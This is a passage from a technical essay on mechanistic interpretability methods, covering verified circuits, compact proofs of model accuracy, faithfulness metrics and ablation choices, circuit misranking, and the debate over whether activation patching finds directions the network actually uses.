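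A worst-case guarantee covers every input in a stated region $\mathcal{Z}$:

$$\|f_C(z)-f_N(z)\| \le \delta \quad \text{for all } z \in \mathcal{Z},$$

where $f_C$ and $f_N$ are the outputs of the circuit and the network, and $\delta$ is the tolerance. A single counterexample makes the statement false. If the region is continuous, sampling can refute the statement but can't establish it, so researchers need a proof. They also need a region that contains the difficult inputs. The circuit that always answers "different" passes perfectly on any region without equal pairs.

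### Checking a circuit with a verifier

A neural-network verifier is a program that tries to prove that no input meeting a given condition makes the network produce an unwanted output. The simplest version computes a range for each neuron, layer by layer. For example, if $x$ and $y$ are both between 0 and 1, then $x-y$ is between −1 and 1. These ranges are often too wide because the calculation ignores how the values depend on each other. The same rule gives −1 to 1 for $x-x$, which is always 0. If the ranges are too wide to complete the proof, the verifier can split the input region into smaller pieces and try again.

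Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, used a verifier to search for circuits in image networks. A verifier accepts only one network, so they joined the circuit and the full network into one with a shared input and both sets of outputs. The verifier tries to prove that the two outputs never differ by more than $\delta$. The search starts with the whole network and goes through its components from the last layer to the first, removing each one if the verifier can prove that the remaining circuit still meets this bound.

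Each circuit covers three example images of the same kind and every image that differs from one of them by at most a small amount in each pixel. Components outside the circuit are set to zero. For comparison, Hadad and colleagues ran the same search but checked agreement only on the three images.

| Network | Components | Size, ordinary search | Ordinary circuits that pass on the whole region | Size, certified search | Time per certified circuit |
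|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (objects) | 72 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 min |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 48 | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 min |
| MNIST (digits) | 34 | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 min |
| TaxiNet (runways) | 8 | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 min |

All the certified circuits pass on the whole region, because the certified search removes nothing without a proof. The ordinary search took less than a second, but most of its circuits failed on some inputs very close to the images used to find them. A search that also sampled slightly altered images would probably be a stronger baseline.

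For the three classifiers, the certificate limits only the logit of the correct class, with a tolerance of 2 for digits. The other nine logits can take any value, so a certified circuit can still choose a different digit from the network. When the researchers limited all ten logits, with a tolerance of 4, the certified circuits kept 28 of the 34 neurons on average. Circuits certified over larger regions also kept more neurons. Allowing each pixel to change by 0.05 instead of 0.01 raised the average from 16 neurons to 29, which is most of the network.

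These networks are also tiny. Even at the CIFAR-10 rate of about 41 seconds per component, one pass through GPT-2 Small's 32,491 edges would take more than two weeks, and each query would be far harder because the network is much larger.

### Guarantees over patched values

Setting the components outside a circuit to zero is somewhat arbitrary, so Hadad and colleagues also certified circuits against a range of replacement values. The circuit processes a fixed image, while the components outside it may take any values the full network would produce on some image in the region. To encode this, they fed the circuit its outside values from the full network, which runs on a separate input.

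This guarantee depends heavily on the size of the region. If the replacement values come from almost identical images, the components outside the circuit keep nearly their original values and still contribute much of the computation. When the region shrinks to the original image, patching changes nothing, and even an empty circuit passes. Consistent with this, certified circuits on MNIST had 11 neurons on average with a pixel change of 0.005 and 23 with a change of 0.05. In one experiment that combined both kinds of guarantee, the search returned an empty circuit, which the researchers left out of the results. With a small region, the certificate shows that the circuit tolerates small disturbances in other components, but gives little evidence that it could do the task alone.

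### Four kinds of minimal circuit

Researchers usually want the smallest circuit that passes, but "smallest" can mean several things. Hadad and colleagues illustrate this with a toy network that has two binary inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and six components. One component computes $x_2$, two compute $x_1$, two compute $x_1 \oplus x_2$, and one is always 0. Here $x_1 \oplus x_2$ is 1 when exactly one of the two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. The network combines all six components with $\oplus$, so equal components cancel in pairs and the output is $x_2$.

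| Guarantee | Meaning | Circuit that meets it but not the next |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | There is a component whose removal breaks the circuit | all six components |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single component breaks it | $x_2$, $x_1$, $x_1$ |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components breaks it | $x_1$, $x_1 \oplus x_2$ |
| Cardinally minimal | No smaller circuit passes | $x_2$ (the strongest guarantee) |

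The circuits in the last two rows both match the network exactly on every input and have no unnecessary parts, but one reads $x_2$ directly and the other computes it by cancelling $x_1$. A researcher could not use even a perfect certificate to decide which of them to call the mechanism.

Stronger guarantees take more queries. For $n$ components, a binary search finds a quasi-minimal circuit in about $\log n$ queries, and repeated passes find a locally minimal one in at most about $n^2$. A single pass is enough for subset-minimality under monotonicity, which means that adding components to a passing circuit never makes it fail. The search keeps a component only if removing it breaks the current circuit, and under monotonicity, removing it would also break every smaller circuit within it.

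Hadad and colleagues prove monotonicity under two conditions. The patching region must contain the input region, and the network must be able to produce any mixture of activations from different inputs on a single input. An ordinary layered network can't meet the second condition unless its later layers are constant, because the values in one layer determine those in the next. The certificates of agreement don't depend on the second condition, but the proof of subset-minimality does.

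The search for the smallest circuit overall used blocking sets, which are groups of components whose removal breaks the full network's behaviour. Under monotonicity, every passing circuit must contain at least one component from each blocking set. The size of the smallest collection that does so is therefore a lower bound on circuit size, and if that collection passes verification, it is the smallest circuit. On the 34-neuron network, checking every group of up to three neurons can take 6,579 queries per image. Some circuits from the single-pass search matched the lower bound.

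### Certificates inside language models

Verifiers can't yet handle this kind of circuit search in a language model, but they can check narrower claims. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, 2026) tested two of the duplicate-token heads in the IOI circuit. They tried to prove that the token a head attends to most stays the same when every number in the prompt's token vectors changes by up to $\epsilon$. On 60 unmodified prompts, the first head behaved as expected on all 60 and the other did on 36. With $\epsilon = 0.0005$, the proof succeeded on all 60 prompts for the first head and on only one for the second.

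Zhang and colleagues say that this gap is invisible when researchers inspect single inputs, although the difference between 60 and 36 was already visible. A failed proof also doesn't show that the head's attention changes, since the bounds may be too loose. Each region has a radius of 0.001 to 0.002, only 3–7% of the distance to the nearest word substitution, so it contains no other actual sentence. For later layers, the method estimates one error term by sampling and multiplies it by a safety factor, which is weaker than a strict proof.

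Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, studied sparse autoencoders, separate networks trained to reconstruct a layer's activations from a small number of active features. Researchers label these features and treat them as a description of what the model represents. Their certificate gives an upper limit on how far the reconstruction can be from the real activations across a region that includes other sentences, formed by replacing words with synonyms.

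In GPT-2, the gap grew in later layers. Direct searches for bad inputs also found larger errors there, so loose bounds don't fully explain the growth. Retraining one autoencoder for verification reduced its certified gap by about 90%, but only two or three of its 20 most active features could be proved to stay among the top 20. This instability may come partly from the model itself, since replacing a single word with a synonym changed its next-token prediction 21% of the time. Ladner and Althoff had to certify each layer separately, using a region built from activations at that layer, because verifiers do not yet scale to the whole model.

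### Compact proofs

A different approach is to prove how accurate a network is over its whole input distribution, using an explanation of its mechanism to shorten the proof. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) introduced this approach in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained 151 transformers, each with one layer and one attention head, to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The models' average accuracy was 99.92%.

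The networks solve the task by attending more to larger numbers and copying what they attend to. A number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as a number that is 1 smaller, so if the input is 50 and three 49s, the 50 gets just over half of the attention.

Each proof has two parts. One is a program that computes a number from the network's weights, and the other is a mathematical argument that this number can never exceed the network's true accuracy. The length of a proof is roughly the number of arithmetic operations the program needs. Gross and colleagues wrote 102 such programs, including these:

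| Proof | Operations | Accuracy guaranteed, average |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | $2^{47}$ | 99.9% |
| Cubic | $2^{25}$ | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, with a further shortcut for attention | $2^{21}$ | 31.6% |
| Sub-cubic, with a crude approximation of the direct path from input to output | $2^{21}$ | 0.0003% |

The brute-force proof runs the network on all 16.8 million inputs and counts the correct answers. It gives the exact accuracy but requires no knowledge of how the network works, and the same program would work for a network that used a different algorithm. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) similarly criticizes an earlier study for describing part of a network by listing its output for every input, which is accurate but compresses nothing.

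The cubic proof groups inputs. For the input 12, 40, 7, 31, it checks simpler inputs with the same largest number and the same last number, such as 12, 40, 12, 31 and 7, 40, 7, 31. A property of attention guarantees that if the network is right on all the simpler inputs, it is also right on the original. Grouping makes the proof about four million times shorter and lowers the guaranteed accuracy by less than five percentage points.

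The sub-cubic proofs also use the fact that attention depends mainly on the size of each number. They group many smaller numbers together and assume the worst case within the group. This shortens the proof by another factor of 16 but lowers the guarantee by 25 points.

### Why the bounds become loose

A proof, unlike an ordinary ablation, has to allow for the worst values that the unexplained parts of a network could take. Gross and colleagues call this pessimal ablation.

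Some of the resulting looseness is avoidable. Suppose a program has to find the minimum of $f + g$, where $f = y$, $g = -y$ and $y$ is between 0 and 10. The sum is always 0, but minimising each part separately gives 0 and −10, for a total of −10, because the two minima occur at different values of $y$. The researchers reduced this problem by moving the part of $g$ that depends mostly on $y$ into $f$ before minimising. Without this step, the sub-cubic guarantee would have been 34.9% instead of 70.2%, with about the same amount of computation.

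Other errors have no known structure that a proof can use. If 100 errors of 0.01 each have random signs, they usually add up to about 0.1, but in the worst case they add up to 1. If the right answer leads by 0.5, the network will almost always be correct, but a worst-case proof fails. This happened with the matrix that determines attention, which is a product of several smaller matrices. One pattern in it is about 620 times stronger than the next, so a simple approximation of the full product is accurate. But when the researchers saved computation by approximating each smaller matrix separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, and the guarantee became trivial.

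Depth makes this worse. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) gives the general form of the bound,

$$\varepsilon_\ell \le K_\ell\,\varepsilon_{\ell-1} + t_\ell ,$$

where $\varepsilon_\ell$ is the error after layer $\ell$, $K_\ell$ is the most that the layer can magnify an existing error, and $t_\ell$ is the new error it adds. If every layer can double the error and adds 0.1, the bound after 12 layers is about 410.

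That paper tries to remove another obstacle, the need to write each proof by hand. It derives a general method for constructing proofs from crosscoders, which reconstruct the activations of many layers from one shared set of features. On a language model with 33 million parameters, the errors were too large for a useful guarantee about the whole model, but the bounds were informative for individual MLP layers. As a more practical by-product, training a crosscoder to reduce one of the error terms, which measures how much features interfere at the same neuron, produced features that act more independently.

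### Two explanations compared by proof

The clearest evidence that proofs can help evaluate explanations comes from networks trained on group operations, for which different teams had proposed different algorithms. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, trained 100 networks to combine two rearrangements of five objects. There are 120 such rearrangements, so there are 14,400 possible pairs.

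Their program takes the network's weights and a proposed explanation, but it doesn't assume that the explanation is true. It works in four steps:

1. Build an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. For each pair of inputs, find a lower bound on how far the right answer leads in the idealised network.
3. Find an upper bound on how much the real network's outputs could differ from the idealised ones.
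4. Count the pairs for which the lead is larger than the difference.

If the right answer leads by 5 and the difference can reduce that lead by at most 3, the real network must also be correct. A false explanation can't raise the guarantee above the true accuracy, but it usually makes the difference in step 3 too large for the proof to succeed.

The explanation by Wu, Jaburi and colleagues gave a guarantee near 100% for about half of the networks and 0% for most of the others, in about a third of the time brute force took. An earlier explanation, based on groups of inputs to which a neuron responds in the same way, gave 0% for every network. When the team examined the networks on which its own explanation had failed, it found that many did not work the way the explanation described.

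They treat a tight guarantee as strong evidence for an explanation, but a guarantee of 0% as only weak evidence against one, because the explanation may be partly right or the program's bound may have been too loose. They argue that interventions had the opposite weakness here, because experiments that seemed to support the earlier explanation gave similar results on a network where that explanation could not be true.

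### Is a short, tight proof evidence of a mechanism?

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs because they measure two qualities of a good explanation, accuracy (by how tight the bound is) and simplicity (by how short the proof is). Unlike faithfulness scores, compact proofs must also account for the whole network. In the earlier toy case of two identical parallel circuits, a proof based on only one circuit would have to assume worst-case behavior from the other, and would probably fail.

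The main objection is that the theorem concerns only behaviour. It establishes, for example, that the network is correct on at least 95% of inputs, and the explanation only reduces the computation needed to prove this. Good understanding may make a short proof possible, but a short proof is evidence of understanding only if short proofs are unlikely without it. Gross and colleagues found that shorter proofs tended to leave less of the network unexplained. But they designed their proofs with the mechanism already in mind, so their sample was unlikely to include short proofs that don't rely on it.

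Verifiers provide such proofs. The certificates for image networks cover infinitely many inputs, which no brute-force proof could do, and the verifier works without an explanation of the algorithm. The cubic proof is a milder example. It is much shorter than the brute-force proof and guarantees 95.3%, but it doesn't use the claim that the network attends more to larger numbers. The proofs that use this claim guarantee far less. The tightest of the short proofs therefore provides almost no evidence for the most interesting part of the explanation.

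I think the objection is right about the theorem but too strong about the proof as a whole. The program for group operations has to show that the real network stays close to an idealised one that follows the explanation in order to prove its conclusion about accuracy. That intermediate result is much better evidence about the mechanism than the accuracy figure, and researchers could report it separately. It still wouldn't rule out another explanation that gives an equally short and tight proof.

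Researchers can also include a proposed algorithm in the statement they prove. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) uses a solver either to prove that a circuit makes the same decision as a symbolic program on every input in a stated domain or to find a counterexample. When the circuit is too hard to encode, the solver checks a simpler stand-in, and the paper reports these cases separately. A proof about the stand-in applies to the circuit only if the two match. Even a direct proof that the circuit and the program make the same decisions does not show that they go through the same intermediate steps.

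## How the score and the ablation change the verdict

Intervals, hypothesis tests and proofs all begin with a score the researcher has chosen. For circuits, this score is usually faithfulness, but researchers use that word for several quantities, and a circuit can do well on one and badly on another.

### Performance and similarity

Mueller and colleagues point out that papers measure faithfulness for two different purposes. Some researchers want to find the components that help a model do a task. Others want every component with a strong effect on the task, including those that make the model worse at it. Their benchmark has a separate measure for each purpose. Both use the normalised faithfulness $f$, which is 0 for a fully ablated network and 1 for a circuit that matches the full one. Each search method has to produce circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the network's edges to all of them.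 With $C_k$ for a circuit that keeps a share $k$ of the edges, the measures are

$$\mathrm{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \mathrm{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1-f(C_k)|\,dk .$$

CPR, the circuit performance ratio, is better when it is higher. CMD, the circuit-model distance, is better when it is closer to 0.

Performance and similarity can rank two circuits in opposite orders when one circuit outperforms the full network. A circuit can do this by leaving out components that push against the right answer, such as the heads in GPT-2 Small that lower the logit of the correct name. Suppose the full network has an average logit difference of 3.5 and the fully ablated one 0.5. Circuit A scores 4.1, so $f = 3.6/3.0 = 1.2$. Circuit B, with the same number of edges, scores 3.2, so $f = 2.7/3.0 = 0.9$. A performs better, but B is more similar to the network, because its $f$ is 0.1 away from the network's value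 of 1 and A's is 0.2 away. The certified image circuits described earlier are an extreme case. They recognised far more of the pictures chosen to fool classifiers than the full network did, so they would score very well on performance and very badly on similarity.

Mueller and colleagues consider both measures valid and recommend CMD to researchers who want to explain the whole algorithm. But both integrals weight all circuit sizes equally, so circuits that keep more than half of the network's edges get half the weight. Few people would offer such a large circuit as an explanation, so a good result on either measure is weak evidence about the small circuits that researchers usually publish.

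### Six choices in one ablation

Even with a fixed formula, the result depends on how the researcher ablates the rest of the network. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices:

| Choice | Examples |
|---|---|
| Units of the graph | attention heads and MLPs, single neurons |
| What to ablate | a component's output, one edge, a whole path |
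| Replacement value | zero, random noise, an average, the value from another prompt |
| Token positions | all of them, or only those the circuit specifies |
| Direction | damage a clean run, or restore a corrupted one |
| Set | the circuit, or everything outside it |

They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made the same six choices.

The IOI circuit's published score, 87% of the logit difference, came from replacing the outputs of whole heads with averages at particular token positions. When Miller and colleagues ablated edges instead, the circuit scored much higher. Using values from other prompts instead of averages gave lower scores, and so did ablating at every token position. Some combinations gave scores above 100% and others below 0%. Ablating edges at particular positions, the combination closest to the original hypothesis, gave a median well above 100%, so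 the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the model did.

The score also depends on whether you average before or after dividing. Suppose the network's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 0.5 on another, and the circuit's is 3 and 1. Dividing the circuit's average by the network's gives 2/2.25, or 89%. Dividing on each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, which average to 137.5%. The IOI paper used the first calculation, and Miller and colleagues got much higher numbers with the second. Scores on individual prompts varied enormously, with a few in the tens of thousands of percent. The circuit therefore matches the model on average partly because prompts where it scores too high offset those where it scores too low.

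There may be no correct choice of ablation, as one compiled network shows. The network computes what share of the tokens so far are "x", and one of its edges tells an attention head where each token is in the sequence. Token positions are the same for every input of a given length, so replacing the edge's value with its value on another input changes nothing, and the edge looks unnecessary. If the value is replaced with zero, the position information is lost and the edge looks essential. An earlier study tested three automated search methods on this network and another compiled one. Its searches replaced values with those from other inputs, but its reference circuit was based on replacing them with zeros, and all three methods appeared to miss part of the circuit. When Miller and colleagues used the same kind of ablation for the searches and the reference circuit, all three methods could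 recover the circuit perfectly.

They conclude that "the task cannot be separated from the ablation methodology". A researcher who wants an IOI circuit to include the mechanism that makes the model output a name at all should replace ablated activations with zeros. One who takes that behavior as given, and wants to know how the model picks the right name, should replace them with averages. On this view, conflicting scores can all be accurate because they measure different things, much as the certified fidelity of the digit networks depended on the share of units swapped. Researchers can address this by stating which ablation they used. But they also use faithfulness to choose between circuits, which requires the better circuit to score higher.

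### Ranking two circuits of the same size

*Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* tested such rankings in October 2026. It used four tasks with published circuits (IOI, Greater-Than, docstring completion and predicting the letters of an acronym) and ten small models built to contain a known circuit. The researchers compared only circuits of equal size, since a larger circuit could score better just by keeping more of the network.

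The researchers gave each circuit two scores. The first, faithfulness, was the negative Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the network's output probabilities and the circuit's on 100 validation prompts. It is 0 when the probabilities are identical and falls as they diverge. The second, $Q$, was held-out agreement, the share of answers on 100 other prompts for which the circuit and the network gave the same answer. (For Greater-Than, $Q$ was instead the share of answers that gave a later year.) To compute $Q$, the researchers always used resampling, which replaces the ablated signals with values from other prompts, called donors. They used the same three donors for every circuit. For faithfulness, they tried resampling, averages and zeros.

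They called a pair misranked if the circuit with the lower $Q$ had the higher faithfulness. They first tested this without any search method, by editing the published circuits, replacing up to 75% of their components. They then ran four search methods 30 times per task: EAP, EAP-IG, ACDC (which removes edges one at a time if the output hardly changes) and Edge-SP (which uses gradient descent to learn which edges to keep). The shares of misranked pairs on the four tasks with published circuits were:

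| Circuits compared | Resampling | Averages | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited, IOI | 6.1% | 24.7% | 19.5% |
| Edited, Greater-Than | 4.4% | 6.2% | 53.4% |
| Edited, docstring | 5.6% | 12.7% | 18.6% |
| Edited, acronym | 7.8% | 20.2% | 33.8% |
| Found by EAP | 15.9% | 23.1% | 44.1% |
| Found by EAP-IG | 24.4% | 46.2% | 37.6% |
| Found by ACDC | 20.6% | 25.2% | 39.9% |
| Found by Edge-SP | 13.2% | 18.8% | 42.9% |

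Faithfulness under resampling misranked between 13.2% and 24.4% of the pairs that the search methods produced. Choosing at random would misrank at most half, so the score is a useful but imperfect guide. Faithfulness under zero ablation did slightly worse than choosing at random on the edited Greater-Than circuits, and it misranked about 70% of pairs in two of the small models with known circuits.

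Three formulas had similar misranking rates on the discovered circuits under resampling: 18.0% for KL divergence, 16.4% for the logit difference and 17.6% for a difference in probabilities. Checking all three would not always have revealed the error, because all three ranked the worse circuit higher in 1,354 of 15,948 comparisons across the three kinds of ablation.

### How much is lost

A misranked pair matters little if the two circuits are almost equally good. With 100 prompts and three donors, $Q$ rests on 300 answers for a task like IOI, so one changed answer moves it by a third of a percentage point. The counts in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* make it possible to separate small reversals from large ones on the four tasks with published circuits:

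| Circuits | Ablation in the faithfulness score | Pairs misranked | Median loss in $Q$, points | Pairs misranked with a loss of 5 points or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited | resampling | 5.7% | 1.00 | 0.7% |
| Edited | averages | 15.5% | 3.00 | 5.9% |
| Edited | zeros | 32.1% | 14.11 | 21.0% |
| Discovered | resampling | 18.0% | 0.67 | 0.7% |
| Discovered | averages | 27.6% | 1.00 | 2.6% |
| Discovered | zeros | 41.2% | 1.67 | 9.5% |

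For discovered circuits under resampling, the median loss of 0.67 points is two answers out of 300. Another set of test prompts could easily reverse such a difference, so the error in some of these pairs may be in $Q$ rather than in faithfulness. Only 36 of the 959 misranked pairs had a loss of five points or more. Discovered circuits probably have higher misranking rates than edited ones because they are closer in quality. The 30 IOI circuits found by EAP-IG had an average $Q$ of 98%, while edited IOI circuits ranged from an average of 99% after one swap to 48% when 75% of the edges had changed.

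Sampling noise can't explain the results for zero ablation. About a fifth of all pairs of edited circuits were misranked with a loss of at least five points, and the median loss was 14 points. Many of these pairs share a circuit, so they are not independent observations, but a researcher who relied on this score could still end up with a much worse circuit as measured by $Q$.

### Is held-out agreement the right standard?

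$Q$ is itself a behavioural score under resampling ablation, so it is unsurprising that faithfulness under resampling agrees with it best. If Miller and colleagues are right that the ablation helps to define the task, a circuit can be better at the task defined by zero ablation and worse at the one defined by resampling. The 53.4% for Greater-Than would then reflect a disagreement between two standards. Someone who preferred zero ablation could compute $Q$ with zeros and might conclude that resampling gives the wrong ranking.

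The results with resampling in both scores avoid this objection, but the scores still measure different things. Suppose the network gives "Mary" a probability of 51% and "John" 49%. One circuit gives them 49% and 51%, so it picks the wrong name, but its KL divergence from the network is only 0.0008. Another gives them 99% and 1%, so it picks the same name as the network, but its divergence is 1.57. On this prompt, $Q$ favours the second circuit, while faithfulness favours the first, which is arguably the better choice.

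Some evidence supports $Q$. The known circuits in the ten small models scored between 97% and 100%, and average scores generally fell as the researchers replaced more of a reference circuit. But the published docstring circuit scored only 34%, below the average for three of the four search methods. The paper says that a circuit can match the network's outputs without recovering the mechanism, and that its results concern behaviour, so its title question remains open. The experiments show that two reasonable behavioural scores often rank circuits differently, and very differently when they use different ablations.

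### Restoring some of the ablated signals

The paper also proposes a cause, which it calls context distortion. The components inside a circuit still compute normally during ablation, but some of their inputs come from another prompt, an average or a vector of zeros. A circuit might score well because it handles these unusual inputs well, even if it is a worse account of what happens in the intact network.

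To test this, the researchers chose 100 pairs of discovered or reference circuits that faithfulness had misranked on both sets of prompts, with a difference in $Q$ of at least half a point. For each pair, they undid part of the ablation by restoring some of the components that receive ablated signals to the values that the intact network produces on the same prompt. They tried ten random selections at each of five levels, from 80% of the eligible components down to 5%. If a selection corrected the ranking on the validation prompts, they checked it on the held-out ones.

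At least one selection corrected the ranking on both sets in 96 of the 100 cases. The 92 successes at the 80% level are weak evidence, because both circuits receive much of the intact network's computation and may get the answer from it. The 60 successes at the 5% level are more informative, and a typical repair at that level involved one receiving component and 17 connections.

The held-out check makes it unlikely that these repairs only fitted the validation prompts. But the researchers did not compare the repairs with other changes of the same size, and they restored signals only in misranked pairs. If two circuits have similar faithfulness scores, many small changes might reverse their order, including changes that turn a correct ranking into a wrong one. The experiment shows that a few ablated signals can decide which circuit ranks higher, but it is weaker evidence that the intact values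 make rankings more accurate in general.

### A patch that works through an inactive pathway

Unusual internal states can also mislead researchers who patch a signal to find out what it represents. Information such as which name comes first in a sentence may involve many neurons at once, so researchers often patch along a direction in the space of activations. With $h$ for the original activation, $h'$ for the activation on another input and $v$ for a direction of length 1, the patched activation is

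$$h_{\text{patched}} = h + (v\cdot h' - v\cdot h)\,v .$$

The patch replaces only the part of $h$ that lies along $v$. Distributed alignment search (DAS) trains $v$ until the patch has the effect the researcher is looking for.

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed how such a search can find a direction that the network does not use. Its simplest example is a network that copies a number $x$ to its output. The network has three hidden units with values $h_1 = x$, $h_2 = 0$ and $h_3 = x$, and its output is $2h_2 + h_3$. Only $h_3$ carries the input to the output, because $h_1$ follows the input but has no effect on the output, and $h_2$ would affect the output but is always 0.

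Suppose the input is 1 and we patch in values from an input of −1. In the plane of $h_1$ and $h_2$, the two activations are $(1,0)$ and $(-1,0)$. Their projections onto the diagonal direction $v = (1,1)/\sqrt2$ are $1/\sqrt2$ and $-1/\sqrt2$, so patching along $v$ moves the activation by $-\sqrt2\,v = (-1,-1)$, from $(1,0)$ to $(0,-1)$. This makes $h_2$ equal to −1, and the output is $2\times(-1)+1 = -1$.

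| Patched | Hidden values | Output |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 1, 0, 1 | 1 |
| $h_1$ | −1, 0, 1 | 1 |
| $h_2$ | 1, 0, 1 | 1 |
| both $h_1$ and $h_2$ | −1, 0, 1 | 1 |
| the diagonal of $h_1$ and $h_2$ | 0, −1, 1 | −1 |
| $h_3$ | 1, 0, −1 | −1 |

The diagonal patch has exactly the same effect on the output as patching $h_3$. But it works by turning on $h_2$, which no input does. Patching both units completely has no effect, which is a warning sign that the diagonal does not represent anything the network uses.

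Makelov and colleagues found a similar pattern in GPT-2 Small. They used DAS to look for a direction that encodes whether the repeated name comes first or second in an IOI prompt. They searched in an MLP layer that earlier work had found to contribute little, and in the residual stream after that layer. The MLP maps 3,072 hidden values to 768 output values, so at least three quarters of the hidden dimensions have no effect on the rest of the model. They then removed the part of each direction that could not affect the rest of the model. In the residual stream, they approximated this as the part that the three name-mover heads do not read.

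| Patched | Fall in the logit difference | Answers changed to the other name |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction found in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction without its ineffective part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Direction found in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same direction without its ineffective part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

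A fall of 100% would make the two names equally likely on average. The MLP direction loses most of its effect when the researchers remove a part of it that should have had no effect, and patching the whole layer makes the model slightly more confident in the right name. The residual-stream direction passes both checks. Overfitting does not explain the MLP result, because the test prompts used different names, objects and sentence templates. Makelov and colleagues even found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers.

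### The reply

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom helped develop DAS, accept the mathematics but reject the word "illusion". They argue that activations naturally vary in directions that later layers ignore, so a useful direction may well have an ineffective part, and finding one is a discovery about how the network represents information.

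Wu and colleagues support this with the toy network. The unit $h_3$ is supposed to be the genuine direction, but when they removed its ineffective part, the patch kept only 20% of its effect. This is because removing part of a direction shortens it, and they did not rescale it to length 1. With rescaling, $h_3$ keeps its full effect, but so does the diagonal, because only one direction in the three-dimensional space affects the output. The test therefore can't distinguish the two directions in this network, with or without rescaling.

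The test does work if $h_1$ and $h_2$ form one component and $h_3$ belongs to another. The effective part of the diagonal is then $h_2$ alone, and patching it has no effect. Makelov and colleagues say in a footnote that the distinction in the toy network depends on the choice of axes. They argue that in a transformer the boundary between an MLP layer and the residual stream is real, and that redrawing the axes would mix activations from different components. This answer is reasonable, but it makes the test depend on an assumption about which parts of the network belong together.

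Wu and colleagues have a stronger argument about the evidence from GPT-2. The MLP direction changed the answer on only 4.2% of prompts, which they regard as a failure to find anything. The logit difference can fall by a large fraction even when no answers change. If a patch lowers the probability of the right name from 50.5% to 50.25%, and the other name has all the remaining probability, the logit difference falls by half. Makelov and colleagues had defended their measure by arguing that several components often contribute to the same signal, so three with this effect could together change the answer. That may be true, but a researcher who required a high interchange intervention accuracy would have rejected this direction.

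Makelov and colleagues also reported the effect in factual recall, where patching along a direction could make a model complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". Wu and colleagues object that each direction came from a single pair of facts and would probably not work on others. Such a direction is evidence only for the trivial algorithm "return the other prompt's answer".

### How common are such pathways?

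Later work has moved from the word "illusion" to the question of when unusual activations do harm. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, found that several common methods, including DAS, regularly produce activations outside a network's natural range. Even a very simple patch can do this. If natural activations fill a circle of radius 1, taking the first coordinate from $(1,0)$ and the second from $(0,1)$ gives $(1,1)$, outside the circle. Grant and colleagues call such a change harmless if later layers ignore it and pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway. They add that the harm depends on the claim being made, since a change that has no effect on the output may still invalidate a claim about what happens in the layers between.

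Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, made this testable by planting hidden pathways in four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every benchmark prompt, and Liu and Chen could switch them off to see which patches depended on them. They then trained DAS on the modified models. On a task that required choosing "he" or "she", between 81% and 100% of its successful patches got most of their effect from the planted pathways, as long as these pushed individual neurons outside their usual range. Liu and Chen designed the pathways to have a large effect, so they may be easier to exploit than natural ones. But the result confirms that a search that optimises only the output will use an inactive pathway if a convenient one exists.

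Rejecting patches that move the activation far from its natural values did not work as a safeguard. On the same task, two common distance measures were worse than guessing at identifying successes that depended on a planted pathway, because the patches that used the pathway tended to stay closer to natural activations than the genuine ones did. Liu and Chen did better by forcing each neuron in later layers to stay within the range it has in normal runs with the same answer, then measuring how much of the patch's effect disappeared. This worked well when a pathway pushed single neurons out of range, but it was unreliable when only the combination of neuron values was unusual.

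In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful patches depended on neurons outside their normal range. Wu and colleagues had argued that Makelov and colleagues' evidence from real language models was not strong, and this result does little to strengthen it. In Qwen2.5-7B, Liu and Chen barred DAS from the directions that carry the real signal, so that any success would be suspicious. About 30% of its successes on subject-verb agreement at the last token depended on neurons outside their normal range. These are only candidates, since nobody knows the true mechanism there. The low figures for GPT-2 and Pythia leave out any pathway that the check can't detect. There is good evidence that inactive pathways can mislead a search, but no reliable estimate of how often they do so in ordinary models.

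### Why more prompts do not help

A larger test set would settle many near-ties between circuits by showing which one really agrees with the model more often, but it would not help a researcher choose which ablation to use. Even with a million prompts, the edge that carries token positions in the compiled network would still be essential under zero ablation and unnecessary under resampling.

If faithfulness really ranks a worse circuit higher, more data makes the wrong choice more likely. Suppose the worse circuit's average KL divergence is 0.07 lower, which is the median gap among the edited circuits misranked under resampling on the four published tasks. Suppose also that the difference between the circuits has a standard deviation of 0.5 across prompts. The worse circuit would then get the better score about 92% of the time with 100 prompts, and almost always with 1,000.

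The diagonal patch in the toy network is an even clearer case. For any two inputs, it produces exactly the output the copying algorithm predicts, so its interchange intervention accuracy is 1. The betting method would certify the patch as more than 90% accurate after 62 trials, the same number needed for $h_3$, the unit that actually carries the input.

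## How a flexible mapping can make a perfect score empty

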